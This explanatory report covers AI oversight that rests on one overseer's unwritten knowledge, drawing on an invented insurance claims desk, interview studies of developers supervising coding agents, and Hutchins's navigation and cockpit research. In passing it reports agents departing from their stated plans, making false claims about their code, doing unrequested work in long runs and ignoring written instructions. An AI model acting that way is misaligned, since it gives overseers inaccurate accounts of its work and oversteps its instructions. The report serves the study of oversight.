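# When oversight of AI systems depends on one person's unwritten knowledge

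## What does it mean for AI oversight to rest on one person's unwritten knowledge?

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring it, judging its outputs or actions, and correcting or stopping it when needed. The overseer is the person who does this work, whatever their job title. Some AI systems are agents, which plan and take actions with tools as well as answering questions. Others do one narrow job, such as extracting the text from a scanned form. An organisation's AI tools are loosely integrated when they share no common record or control, so a person has to carry information and decisions between them. That person learns things about the tools that appear in no manual, such as which outputs to doubt and what tends to go wrong after an update, and the oversight then rests on this knowledge. If nobody has written it down, the organisation may have working oversight that it cannot hand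 to a successor or show to an auditor.

### What an overseer needs

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight for some systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so an overseer is effective when they are in a position to reduce it. The paper sets out four conditions for this, and an overseer must meet all four to be effective.

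- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or to its effects, for instance with a stop button or the right to override a recommendation. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge can have gaps as long as it suffices for the job.
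- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep rules this out. So does a monitoring job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests suitable weight in doing so. A hiring manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also guard against unfairness may find that the two duties conflict.

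An overseer who has only a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough to judge it, and one who has only a split second to override an output may not press the button in time. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 expert seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues add that overseers need resources and clear duties as well as time. Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and leave open how effective it must be in a given setting.

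Unwritten knowledge gives the overseer epistemic access, a condition that is hard to meet when tools are loosely integrated. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. The paper argues that monitoring gets worse when cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems". When tools are loosely integrated, the overseer has to combine the fragmented cues mentally, if they are combined at all.

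All four conditions describe the overseer and their situation, and none requires that anyone else share the overseer's knowledge or that it be written down. A person whose knowledge exists nowhere else could therefore meet every condition, and by this definition their oversight would be fully effective. The definition that Gaube and colleagues propose largely allows this too, since they measure effectiveness by how far oversight lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. However, they also say that oversight must be deliberate, with people explicitly assigned and trained for it, and that it often needs several people. A supervisor who ended up checking AI tools without being explicitly assigned to do so would not meet their definition, though she is an overseer in the wider sense used here. Adding people can also make it unclear who is responsible, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found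 when they worked through the case of a hiring system with two designated overseers.

### The claims desk

A constructed example makes the problem easier to see. The insurer, the supervisor and the figures are all invented.

One supervisor at an insurer checks about 200 claims a day. Each claim passes through four tools. A document reader extracts text from customers' forms, a triage model scores how urgently the claim needs a closer look, and a letter-writing assistant drafts the reply. The fourth tool is a spreadsheet, and the supervisor copies the results into it because the tools don't exchange records. She can affect what happens to each claim by correcting a date, changing a score or holding back a letter, but even if she did nothing else for eight hours, she would have only about 144 seconds per claim.

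She manages because she does not check everything equally. Over the years she has formed five habits, and she has written none of them down:

1. She distrusts dates that the document reader has taken from faxed forms.
2. She rechecks a batch of triage scores whenever the supplier updates the model.
3. She gives little weight to agreement between two tools that work from the same extracted text.
4. She knows which adjuster (an employee who investigates and settles claims) to ring about an odd case.
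5. She senses when a letter reads wrongly, often before she can point to the fault.

The third habit is the least obvious. Suppose the document reader misreads 3 March as 8 March. The triage model and the letter-writing assistant both receive the wrong date and use it. Their outputs would agree whether or not the date was right, so their agreement is not evidence that it was, though a newcomer might take it as confirmation. To check the date, the supervisor has to open the original form.

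### Unwritten is not the same as unsayable

All five habits are uncodified knowledge, meaning knowledge that nobody has written down, whether or not somebody could. Tacit knowledge is uncodified knowledge that its holder cannot readily put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic statement of the idea in *Tacit Knowing* (1962): "There are things that we know but cannot tell". His first examples were riding a bicycle and swimming, and he held that the same is true of recognition. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, but almost any description they could give of it would fit millions of others. Physicians learn at the bedside to recognise a disease, a skill they cannot get from a textbook's list of symptoms.

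The supervisor's sense that a letter reads wrongly looks like knowledge of this sort, but she could explain her distrust of faxed dates in one sentence, and probably hasn't because nobody asked. Writers on management often call both tacit, a habit that the economists Cowan, David and Foray set out to correct in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000). Their scheme, which Kimble lays out in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, separates knowledge that people have already articulated from knowledge that they could articulate but have not, and both of these from knowledge that nobody can articulate. For the middle group, whether to write it down depends on the costs and benefits.

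Cowan and colleagues also point out that scientists may know their written rules so well that they never consult them, and a visitor then wrongly concludes that they rely on intuition. Something similar could be true at the claims desk, where the supervisor may have read about the problem with faxed forms in the supplier's manual years ago and forgotten the source. So an observer who sees an overseer working without notes learns little about whether the overseer's knowledge could be written down. An insurer that assumes all five habits are intuition will not try to record any of them, but if it expects to record all five, it will probably fail with the fifth.

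### What hangs on one person

Key-person risk is the harm an organisation would suffer if one particular person became unavailable. The definition in Open Risk Manual's *Key Person Risk* also covers a person who stays but stops performing as expected. Software engineers measure this risk by the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough people who know it. They call this number the truck factor or bus factor, and at the claims desk it is one.

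The supervisor holds only part of the knowledge the desk needs. Distributed cognition is the study of thinking as something done by people, tools and records together. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) takes a whole ship's bridge or airline cockpit as its unit of analysis, and Hutchins had studied both at first hand. On this view, the history of a difficult claim is partly in the spreadsheet and partly in the memory of the adjuster who knows the customer, but only the supervisor knows how to bring these together.

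### Three separate questions

People who ask whether the oversight at such a desk is "good enough" may be asking whether it works today, whether anyone else could do it, or whether an outsider could tell if it works. These questions can have different answers, as four hypothetical versions of the desk show, but it is easy to mistake a yes to one for a yes to the others.

| Version of the claims desk | Does it work today? | Could anyone else do it? | Could an outsider tell? |
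| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The supervisor's habits catch the errors that matter. Nobody else knows the habits, and she keeps no record of her checks. | Yes | No | No |
| The same, but a deputy has sat beside her for a year and learned the habits by watching. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The insurer plants known errors among the claims and she catches nearly all of them. No colleague comes close. | Yes | No | Yes, for errors like those planted |
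| A written checklist tells any clerk to accept a date when two tools agree on it. | No | Yes | Yes |

The deputy in the second version is an improvement because the desk can keep working when the supervisor is ill. An auditor is no better off, though, and must now take two people's judgement on trust. The checklist in the last version is bad oversight, but a reviewer who knows that both tools depend on the same extracted text can find its flaw by reading it. Writing a procedure down makes it easier to transfer and criticise, but does not by itself make it correct.

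Planting known errors, as in the third version, is a seeded-error test. It can show how many errors of a given kind an overseer catches but not how she catches them, so a reviewer is left unsure how she would do with a kind of error that nobody thought to plant. Oversight is fully inspectable when someone other than the overseer can examine and test the grounds for her judgments as well as her performance.

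The first version is the troublesome one because, from outside, it looks much like a desk where the overseer has stopped paying attention. In both cases the spreadsheet shows some 200 approved claims a day and an occasional correction. A week without corrections might mean that the tools did well, or that the supervisor approved whatever they produced. Gaube and colleagues warn that simply having overseers can create an illusion of control, and that it is difficult to test whether oversight meets a legal requirement because the criteria are hard to make measurable. The claims desk has a more basic problem, which is that the supervisor leaves no record of checks that found nothing wrong.

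The answer to the first question can also change while the same person stays in the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems wears down abilities that oversight needs, including vigilance and critical thinking. It is a position paper that draws on studies of AI use and older research on automation. It does not track overseers over time, so the size and speed of any decline in a job like the supervisor's remain unknown. If the argument is right, a good result last year is only limited evidence of how well the supervisor would do this year, and an insurer relying only on the supervisor's reputation would be slow to notice the change.

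### Where the evidence comes from

There is little direct evidence on this. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) reviewed the research on AI oversight and found that most of it is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Few researchers have watched people oversee AI systems in their ordinary work, and even fewer have studied oversight that depends on one person. Much of what we can say about the claims desk therefore comes from other fields: distributed cognition, research on tacit knowledge, methods for recording what experts know, software engineering research on departing staff, and auditing practice.

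These findings, including those from software engineering, need some care when applied to AI oversight. *Knowledge Lever Risk Management for Software Engineering* (2026) contrasts the expertise that leaves with an engineer with the codified knowledge that remains, such as source code and records of design decisions. A programmer's successor can at least read the code, while the claims supervisor's successor would inherit a spreadsheet of approved claims and a triage model that the supplier may since have updated.

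## What does one person who supervises several AI tools actually do?

The closest evidence comes from software development, where people already hand whole tasks to AI agents and then decide whether to accept the result. Researchers in two studies interviewed developers about how they do this, and a case study at a Brazilian bank describes one engineer who used several AI tools to do work planned for a team of four. In all three studies, the overseer not only checks finished output but also writes instructions, divides up the work, carries information between tools and decides which agent to look at next. The overseers wrote down much of what they told the agents, but far less about how they judged the results.

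### Before, during and after an agent's work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least once a week, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms reluctant to talk. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, without telling them what oversight meant, and sorted the answers into four forms of work: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review.

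Control in advance means setting limits and giving background before handing over a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another repeatedly revised a file of base instructions about the project, which he called "the most important asset". This is called a context file, and an agent reads it before or during its work. The agent may not follow every instruction in it. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), agents complied on average with about 60% of the written instructions that the researchers could check. Some participants hardly used these controls, and one worked with an agent that a different team had set up.

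In joint planning, developers drafted a plan with the agent and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. If the agent kept misunderstanding the task, one of them would write the crucial lines of code himself. It was hard to know beforehand how much guidance to give. One developer relied on a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong and what "it gets right almost all the time". He also said that he used the agent's default mode and had hardly changed its configuration, so he had probably not put what he had learned about its weaknesses into its settings.

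Participants rarely monitored agents live. For serious work, they mostly delegated small tasks that an agent finished within about a minute, which left little to watch. When they did watch, they relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One participant noticed that an agent starts doing things nobody asked for after 30 minutes to an hour. Another found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

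Participants talked most about reviewing the code afterwards, and how closely they reviewed it depended on what was at stake. One read and approved every line because his colleagues made decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was slow because participants had not written the code themselves, and whenever they asked the agent to fix one fault, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

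The researchers acknowledge that the neat order of these four forms partly reflects the order of their questions. The study also relies on people's accounts of their own work. Nobody counted the errors they caught or missed, so the interviews show what the work involves but not how well anyone does it.

### Four shortcuts in review

The developers used shortcuts because reading everything took too long. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but each shortcut relies on an assumption that can be false. Other researchers have tested most of these assumptions, usually on coding agents.

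Several developers judged the agent's plan and paid little attention to how it carried the plan out. This assumes that agents do what their plans say. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) checked this in *From Plan to Action*, using 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix reported software problems. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, change the code and test the change, but nothing enforced it. Agents running on GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and those running on DeepSeek-V3 often left out steps or took them in a different order. A reviewer who read only the plan would have believed that the agent ran tests it had skipped. Plans still have some value as evidence, since agents followed them more closely in the runs that succeeded. The plans were generic ones that came with the agent, and the models are no longer new, so the results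 don't show how often a current agent departs from a plan it has drafted with a developer.

Other developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. That works only if the tests cover everything that matters. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at runs in which an agent tested its code change and the tests passed. Even when the agent had run the part of the test suite that the hidden grading tests belonged to, 28% of the changes failed those hidden tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined the tests that came with 28 speed improvements that agents wrote and software projects accepted. In 17 cases, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so a pass could not show that the improvement worked.

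*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) points out that a change can pass every available test and still break a business rule that nobody has put into the project's files. An expert who knows the rule will see the problem, but if the team only talks about it, the next agent can make the same mistake and pass the same tests.

The third shortcut was to skim the agent's output, explanations and summaries, assuming a serious error would stand out. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) suggests that it often won't. In 188 failed runs, agents made about 25 false claims per run about the code, the requirements or the fix, and only about one of the 25 led directly to a defect. Someone who spots a false claim while skimming has therefore probably not found one that led directly to a defect.

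In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants short programming tasks to complete with an agent. In some tasks they planted a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal, and they had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

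In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check, but often they just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. One planted defect made a billing function ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should then be zero, but a person has to think of that test. Advanced programmers succeeded in 57% of their attempts and beginners in 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people, respectively.

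Experience with AI agents, however, made no detectable difference. The researchers had chosen the errors themselves, so heavy users may have had little chance to apply any feel they had developed for the mistakes agents habitually make. The experiment is better evidence about how people check unfamiliar work than about what a long-serving overseer knows of a familiar tool. Attention may also fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the latter group, so this may not hold up.

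Finally, developers tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but added, "I'm not a judge of Go". Developers who take this shortcut assume the agent is reliable where they can't judge its work, so they won't notice when that assumption is wrong.

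Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another, at least roughly double the baseline rates. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The rates may be lower in ordinary work, because models that choose from a few fixed options can coincide more easily than agents that write open-ended reports. The claims supervisor already discounts agreement between tools that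 read the same extracted text, and these results suggest that she should be cautious even when two tools work from separate inputs. Disagreement is more useful to her, because if two tools give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong.

### Watching several agents at once

A developer who supervises several agents has to work out which one needs help, while a developer with only one can wait for it to finish. In mid-June 2026, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people who regularly run agents in parallel, and asked them to share their screens and walk through a real project. All the participants came from the researchers' own organisation within Microsoft, and seven were research interns working on doctorates. On average, they estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time with several sessions running (a session is a separate conversation with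 an agent, often in its own window). Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions. The most sessions each participant had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one participant who gave small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

Long and colleagues found five practices:

- **Planning.** Participants split the work, prepared background for each agent and often chose one main task to watch closely. Nine of them had made files or instructions that they could reuse from one session to the next.
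- **Isolating.** They kept agents from interfering with one another, and 11 did so by dividing the code or the tasks. One participant had found that overlapping work took longer to reconcile than it would have taken to do in sequence.
- **Logging.** Seven participants kept text files of decisions and results, both to remind themselves and to give to the next session.
- **Observing.** Ten arranged their screens so that they could see every active session at a glance. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them.
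- **Triaging.** They decided which session needed them now.

The participants used improvised cues to decide which session needed attention. They watched for a spinner or a blinking dot to stop, or checked whether an expected file had appeared. They also looked in when a deployment that should have taken two or three minutes was still running after ten. They were most likely to miss errors and agents' questions, which needed an immediate response. Sometimes they came back to a session and found that the agent had been waiting for a reply.

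Participants also forgot their own instructions. One returned to a window and "couldn't even remember" what they had told Copilot. An overseer who has forgotten the request has no standard for judging the result, because an agent's output may look reasonable and still not be what the person asked for. A log helps, but half of the participants did not describe keeping one.

Live monitoring was rare in the 2025 interviews, while in 2026 all 14 participants described coordination and monitoring as a real burden. The two groups are not comparable, because Long and colleagues deliberately recruited people who run many sessions, so the difference is not good evidence of a change over one year. Longer-running agents may well have contributed, but a simpler explanation is that people have to monitor their agents when they run too many to wait beside each one. Mitchell and colleagues add that people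 who use an agent must divide their attention between pursuing their own goal and overseeing the agent.

### Carrying information between tools

Most of these developers worked with tools that could at least read the same code. When tools share nothing, a person has to move information between them. Bhasker (2026), in *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, describes the old practice of "swivel chair" work, in which someone takes information from one system, interprets it, converts it and enters it into another. The person may copy a value wrongly, forget the context halfway through, or miss that two systems use the same term differently. Bhasker argues that people fall back on rules of thumb when they have too much to do too quickly, and that AI makes this worse by producing more for them to check.

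Someone who supervises several AI tools may have to carry information between them. *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* (2025) calls the users of separate AI tools "human glue" because they keep restating what they want and track by hand how one piece of work depends on another. The available techniques for moving material between applications are still copy-and-paste and drag-and-drop, according to *Intelligent Interaction Techniques (IIxT)* (2026). *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a chain in which one AI tool built a set of files, a second worked on the code repository, and the first then combined the results. Different kinds of tool also take in background information differently, so the person has to prepare it separately for each.

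Oversight includes interpreting information, because the person who carries it may be the only one who sees that two records conflict. The Executable Company's *Your Company Is Not Integrated. Your Best People Are* gives the example of a sale. The customer database shows the deal moving forward, an email shows the customer hesitating, and the finance team knows the price no longer covers the work. Each record may be correct, but anyone who reads only one will be misled. The essay argues that when the person who puts them together leaves, the documents often remain but the ability to make sense of them disappears. It also notes that whoever prepares the summary decides which doubts reach management.

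These are opinion pieces, proposals and one practitioner's method, and none measures how often such work occurs or how many errors it causes, but they do fit the claims desk. When the supervisor copies a triage score into her spreadsheet, she records the score but not her reason for doubting it. Connecting the tools automatically would prevent copying errors but might also remove a chance for her to notice something odd. Two participants who later tried Long and colleagues' tracking tool said that checking on sessions by hand had helped them remember what each agent was doing.

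### One engineer in place of four

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one person held most of the oversight. Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, needed a digital signature platform for people without an account. The bank had planned for four people to do the work in six three-week periods. One engineer, with more than eight years of experience and four at the bank, did it in three periods in August and September 2025.

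| Work | AI tool | Where human judgement came in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out what the product needed | StackSpot, the bank's own agent platform | The engineer worked with the agent |
| Writing detailed specifications | Devin | The engineer worked with the agent |
| Core code, such as business rules and what users see | GitHub Copilot | The engineer reviewed each piece of generated code against the specification |
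| Other code, such as infrastructure and message queues | Devin | The agent worked alone, and its code had to pass automatic checks |
| Final validation before release | None | A human reviewer checked performance, the interface and acceptance |

The distinction between core and other code was not always obvious at first, but it became clear as the engineer saw where the agents' output kept needing correction. This is the same kind of knowledge as the "sense of familiarity" in the 2025 interviews, but here it became a rule about which work to supervise closely.

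The project delivered all five planned features. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-generated code at first review without structural changes, and all 113 integration tests passed. Validation turned up one defect, an accessibility bug, and nobody found any after release. Vilas Boas and colleagues note that the test result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bank's system would not release a feature until its tests passed. The productivity figures are also hard to interpret. The paper describes a fall from 8.93 to 2.2 hours per unit of complexity as a 51% reduction, but it would be about 75%. Another table gives 2.20 as units per hour.

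None of these figures measures the engineer's oversight. A 90% acceptance rate could mean that the code was good or that the reviewer was lenient, so it is as ambiguous as a week without corrections at the claims desk. The low number of defects suggests that the code was good, but the study planted no errors, had no independent observer, and was co-written by the engineer. The "one-person squad" also had help from an accessibility specialist, who signed off each feature.

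The authors call relying on one engineer a "single point of failure" and write that an unplanned absence, a reassignment or a departure would leave the project without continuity. They suggest two remedies. The first is to use the written material that the project produced anyway, which they believe is detailed enough for another engineer to take over midway. The second is to have two engineers who share the knowledge and review each other's direction of the agents, with a part-time product specialist. They present the second remedy as an untested hypothesis, and they don't report testing the first either. No second engineer tried to continue from the documents, and the paper doesn't describe any absence during the nine weeks.

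The first remedy is in some tension with the study's main finding. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that the arrangement depended on the engineer's knowledge of the bank, because that knowledge made the AI's output "evaluable". They also found that undocumented behaviour in older systems was the most frequent source of rework. A successor can learn from a specification what the code should do, but only as far as its author knew and remembered to write it down. To notice what is missing, the successor needs the knowledge that the first engineer used.

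### What the overseers wrote down

Taken together, the three studies show a fairly consistent division between what people recorded and what they kept in their heads.

| Question for the overseer | What some people recorded | What appears to have stayed with the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What should the agent do? | Context files, plans, specifications and lists of forbidden actions | How much guidance a particular task needs |
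| What has happened so far? | Session logs and decision records | Instructions given in sessions without a log |
| Is the result right? | Tests, automatic checks and sign-offs | Which errors to expect from this agent, which unusual case to try, and what made an accepted result acceptable |
| Is it time to step in? | A few home-made dashboards and progress checks | How long is too long, and which session to look at first |

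The right-hand column is less certain than the middle one. Neither interview study was designed to list everything participants had or hadn't written down, so some may have kept notes they never mentioned. Some of this knowledge can clearly be put into words, because participants did so when an interviewer asked. For example, the developer who said that agents go astray after 30 minutes to an hour gave a usable rule, though it may not hold for other agents.

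The division probably exists because people write for the agent. It can't start without instructions, and a new session needs to know what the last one did, so writing these things down helps the overseer the same day. An explanation of why the overseer distrusts a certain kind of output mainly helps a colleague or an auditor, who may never ask for it. If this is right, better tools for instructing agents will produce more documents but may not record more of the overseer's judgement.

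All of this evidence comes from people who work with software, most of them experienced and at a single company. The 2025 interviews and the bank's project also predate the agents now in use. Software suits written records unusually well, since developers can run tests and compare each version of the code with the last. The claims supervisor can't run a test to check whether a letter reads wrongly, so more of her oversight probably depends on things only she knows.

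## Where is the knowledge held: in the person, the tools or the records?

Interviews show what overseers think to mention, which may leave out what they do without noticing. Researchers can also locate this knowledge by watching the work and following how information moves. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins developed this method on US Navy ships in the 1980s and later in airline cockpits. The crews he watched were not overseeing AI, so his findings don't transfer directly, but his method suits any work that people do with instruments and records.

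### Fixing a ship's position

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats a ship's navigation team as a single system that computes where the ship is. On the open sea, one person usually does this work alone. Near a port, where the ship has little room to manoeuvre, a team of up to ten takes over and repeats the procedure about every three minutes. Bazerman outlines it in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of the book:

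1. A sailor on each side of the ship sights landmarks through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale, and reads off each landmark's bearing (its direction in degrees).
2. The sailor reports the number over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge.
3. The recorder writes the number in a log and repeats it aloud.
4. The plotter sets the number on a protractor with a long arm, lines it up with the landmark on the chart and draws a pencil line. The ship must be somewhere on that line.
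5. Lines from three landmarks cross to form a small triangle, which marks the ship's position.

Two lines are enough to give a position, but they would cross neatly even if one was wrong. The third line provides a check, because a wrong bearing enlarges the triangle that the three lines form. Hutchins remarks in a later paper, *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, that a navigator's anxiety generally grows with the size of the triangle. The check works because each line comes from a separate sighting. Two claims tools that read the same extracted text lack this independence, since an error in the text can affect both.

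Knowledge of the ship's position takes a different form at each step. A sailor takes a bearing through a sight and calls out the number, which is lost unless somebody is listening. The bearing is then written in a log and plotted on a chart. The sailor who takes it doesn't need to know where the ship is. The senior navigators understand the whole procedure, but even they work mainly from the log and the chart, and Bazerman notes that nobody is aware of everything at any one moment.

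Some of the work leaves no mark. To choose the next three landmarks, a navigator has to anticipate where the ship will be and pick landmarks whose lines will cross at steep angles. Hutchins's videos show navigators doing this by looking at the chart, or by tracing possible lines with a finger on the chart or in the air above it. Only the final pencil line is officially part of the task, so a study of the official procedure would miss the rest.

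### How a cockpit "remembers"

As an airliner slows to land, its crew has to extend panels on its wings, called slats and flaps, at the right speeds. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew looks them up for every landing. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins follows these speeds through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80.

Suppose the weight display shows 121,600 pounds. One pilot opens a booklet of speed cards to the page for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card lists 227 knots as the lowest safe speed with the slats and flaps in, and 128 knots as the landing speed with the flaps fully out. That pilot reads the speeds aloud and the other repeats them. Each then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of their own airspeed dial. They do this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they still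 have time. On the final approach, they check the two dials against each other and against the card.

When the needle nears a bug, the flying pilot calls for the next flap setting without recalling or even reading a number. Hutchins concludes that "speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds". The bugs replace a memory task with an easier one, judging whether a needle is close to a marker. When he writes that the cockpit remembers, he means that people and instruments together create a record and use it later, not that the instruments have minds.

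Pilots still have to remember which flap setting goes with which bug, because the dial doesn't label them. But both pilots learned this in standard training, and the procedure is in the airline's manual. If one of them fell ill, the other would still know it. Knowledge in a person's head creates key-person risk only when colleagues lack it and can't get it from a record in time.

Designers can destroy an arrangement like this without realising it exists. Hollan and colleagues describe how manufacturers replaced the round airspeed dial with a digital strip and accidentally removed the features pilots used. Pilots had relied on the needle's position among the bugs and seldom thought of their speed as a number. An insurer that replaced the supervisor's spreadsheet could make a similar mistake if nobody had watched how she used it.

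Hutchins based his deliberately simplified account of the cockpit on an airline's operations manual and his observations from more than 100 flights. The account explains how the arrangement can catch errors but doesn't measure how many it catches. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* argues that his account improves on studies of individual pilots but still doesn't describe the cockpit as a working system.

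### Following information from one place to the next

Both studies use a method that an organisation could apply to its own AI oversight. The observer chooses a task and follows each piece of information as it moves between media, for example from a screen to a spoken sentence to a spreadsheet. At each move, the observer notes who or what changed the information, how long the new version lasts and who can see it. In a review of Hutchins's book, the sociologist Bruno Latour describes this as following the representations rather than trying to look inside anyone's mind.

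The observer has to watch real work, because people use their tools in ways that no manual describes. Hollan and colleagues give the example of pilots who display the test pattern on the weather radar to remind themselves that a fuel transfer is under way. A stranger looking at that screen would not know it had anything to do with fuel. The observer therefore has to know the trade well enough to ask sensible questions, which makes the method slow and fairly expensive.

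### Who can see the work

Hutchins uses the term "horizon of observation" for the part of the work that each member of a team can witness. This matters because people make many mistakes. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error in navigation teams that were all performing satisfactorily. The teams caught and corrected virtually all of their errors, so someone who saw only the final positions would not have suspected how many they had made.

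A person can catch an error only if they have access to it, know roughly what the right result would look like and have attention to spare. A different perspective also helps. The sailor taking a bearing may treat it as three digits on a scale, but the plotter has to turn those digits back into a direction and may see at once that the direction makes no sense.

Navigation teams also train people in a useful order. Sailors begin by taking bearings and later move on to jobs that use them. A plotter who receives a bad bearing has therefore usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody planned this overlap.

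Working in view of others also helps novices learn. In one case, a ship was directly west of its harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. On the chart, the novice marked the point four hours' sailing from the harbour, which left no time for the outward trip. If the ship was already one hour from the harbour, for example, it could sail west for only an hour and a half, because the return would take two and a half hours. A more experienced colleague saw the mark and objected. Because the novice had put his reasoning on the chart, the colleague could see both that the answer was wrong and which part of the problem the novice had misunderstood.

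People who can see and hear more of each other's work also get distracted more, and a busy colleague who spots an error may only have time to complain about it. Some ships appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the team and does none of the calculations. The evaluator catches errors that others miss, but often later than someone involved in the calculation would, and the team has one fewer person to do the work. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to measure these trade-offs. Hutchins also concluded from computer simulations of groups, reported in his book, that more communication is not always better.

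### One claim at the claims desk

The same method works at the claims desk. Suppose the date that the document reader misread as 8 March instead of 3 March is the date of an accident on a faxed form. The policy began on 5 March, so it covers an accident on 8 March but not one on 3 March.

| Step | Trace left behind | Who else could see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The document reader extracts "8 March" | The extracted text | Anyone with access to the tool |
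| The triage model gives the claim a low urgency score | The score | Anyone with access to the tool |
| The letter-writing assistant drafts an approval | The draft | Anyone with access to the tool |
| The supervisor copies the date and score into her spreadsheet | A new row | Anyone who opens the spreadsheet |
| She notices that the form came by fax and doubts the date | None | Nobody |
| She opens the original form and reads "3 March" | None | Nobody |
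| She rings the adjuster, who confirms the earlier date | Two people's memories of the call | The adjuster |
| She corrects the date and holds back the letter | The corrected row and the unsent draft | Anyone who opens them |

A reviewer with only the saved files would see a wrong date and then a correct one, and would have to guess what happened in between.

The steps without a written trace differ in where the knowledge is held. Her doubt about the date exists only in her head. She opens the form on a computer, so software could log that step, though the log would not record why she did it. The adjuster now remembers some of what she learned from the call, so the insurer could still recover it if she left, provided somebody knew to ask. Describing all of this as "in her head" would be inaccurate and would suggest a single remedy for several different problems.

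Her sense that a letter reads wrongly is harder to trace. An observer would see her read a draft and hold it back, but not how she reached that decision. The trace would still record which letter she reacted to and what she did next, so the observer could ask her about that specific case.

### The only place where the information meets

A sailor who takes bearings sees only a small part of the work, but several colleagues hear or use the result. The supervisor, by contrast, sees everything that comes out of the four tools, but hardly anybody sees what she does with it. No colleague hears her read a date aloud, and no junior clerk is working up towards her job. If she forgets to check a faxed form, nobody else is in a position to notice.

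Working alone is only part of the problem. A ship's navigator also works alone most of the time, but keeps a plot that another trained navigator could presumably read and continue. A clerk who took over the supervisor's spreadsheet could see the dates she had accepted, but not which ones she had checked against the form.

Remote operations are a closer parallel to AI oversight than a ship's bridge is, because they involve people supervising automated systems through screens. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes operators on shore who monitor ships through displays and control panels and can't look at the water directly. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) considers a port where AI systems schedule docking, route ships and assign equipment. When bad weather brings several ships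 in at once, all these plans have to change together. If each system decides in isolation, the operators may lose track and have to override decisions they only partly understand. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest a shared record of past disruptions and interventions that operators could correct and annotate. They argue from imagined scenarios and did not test the idea in a port.

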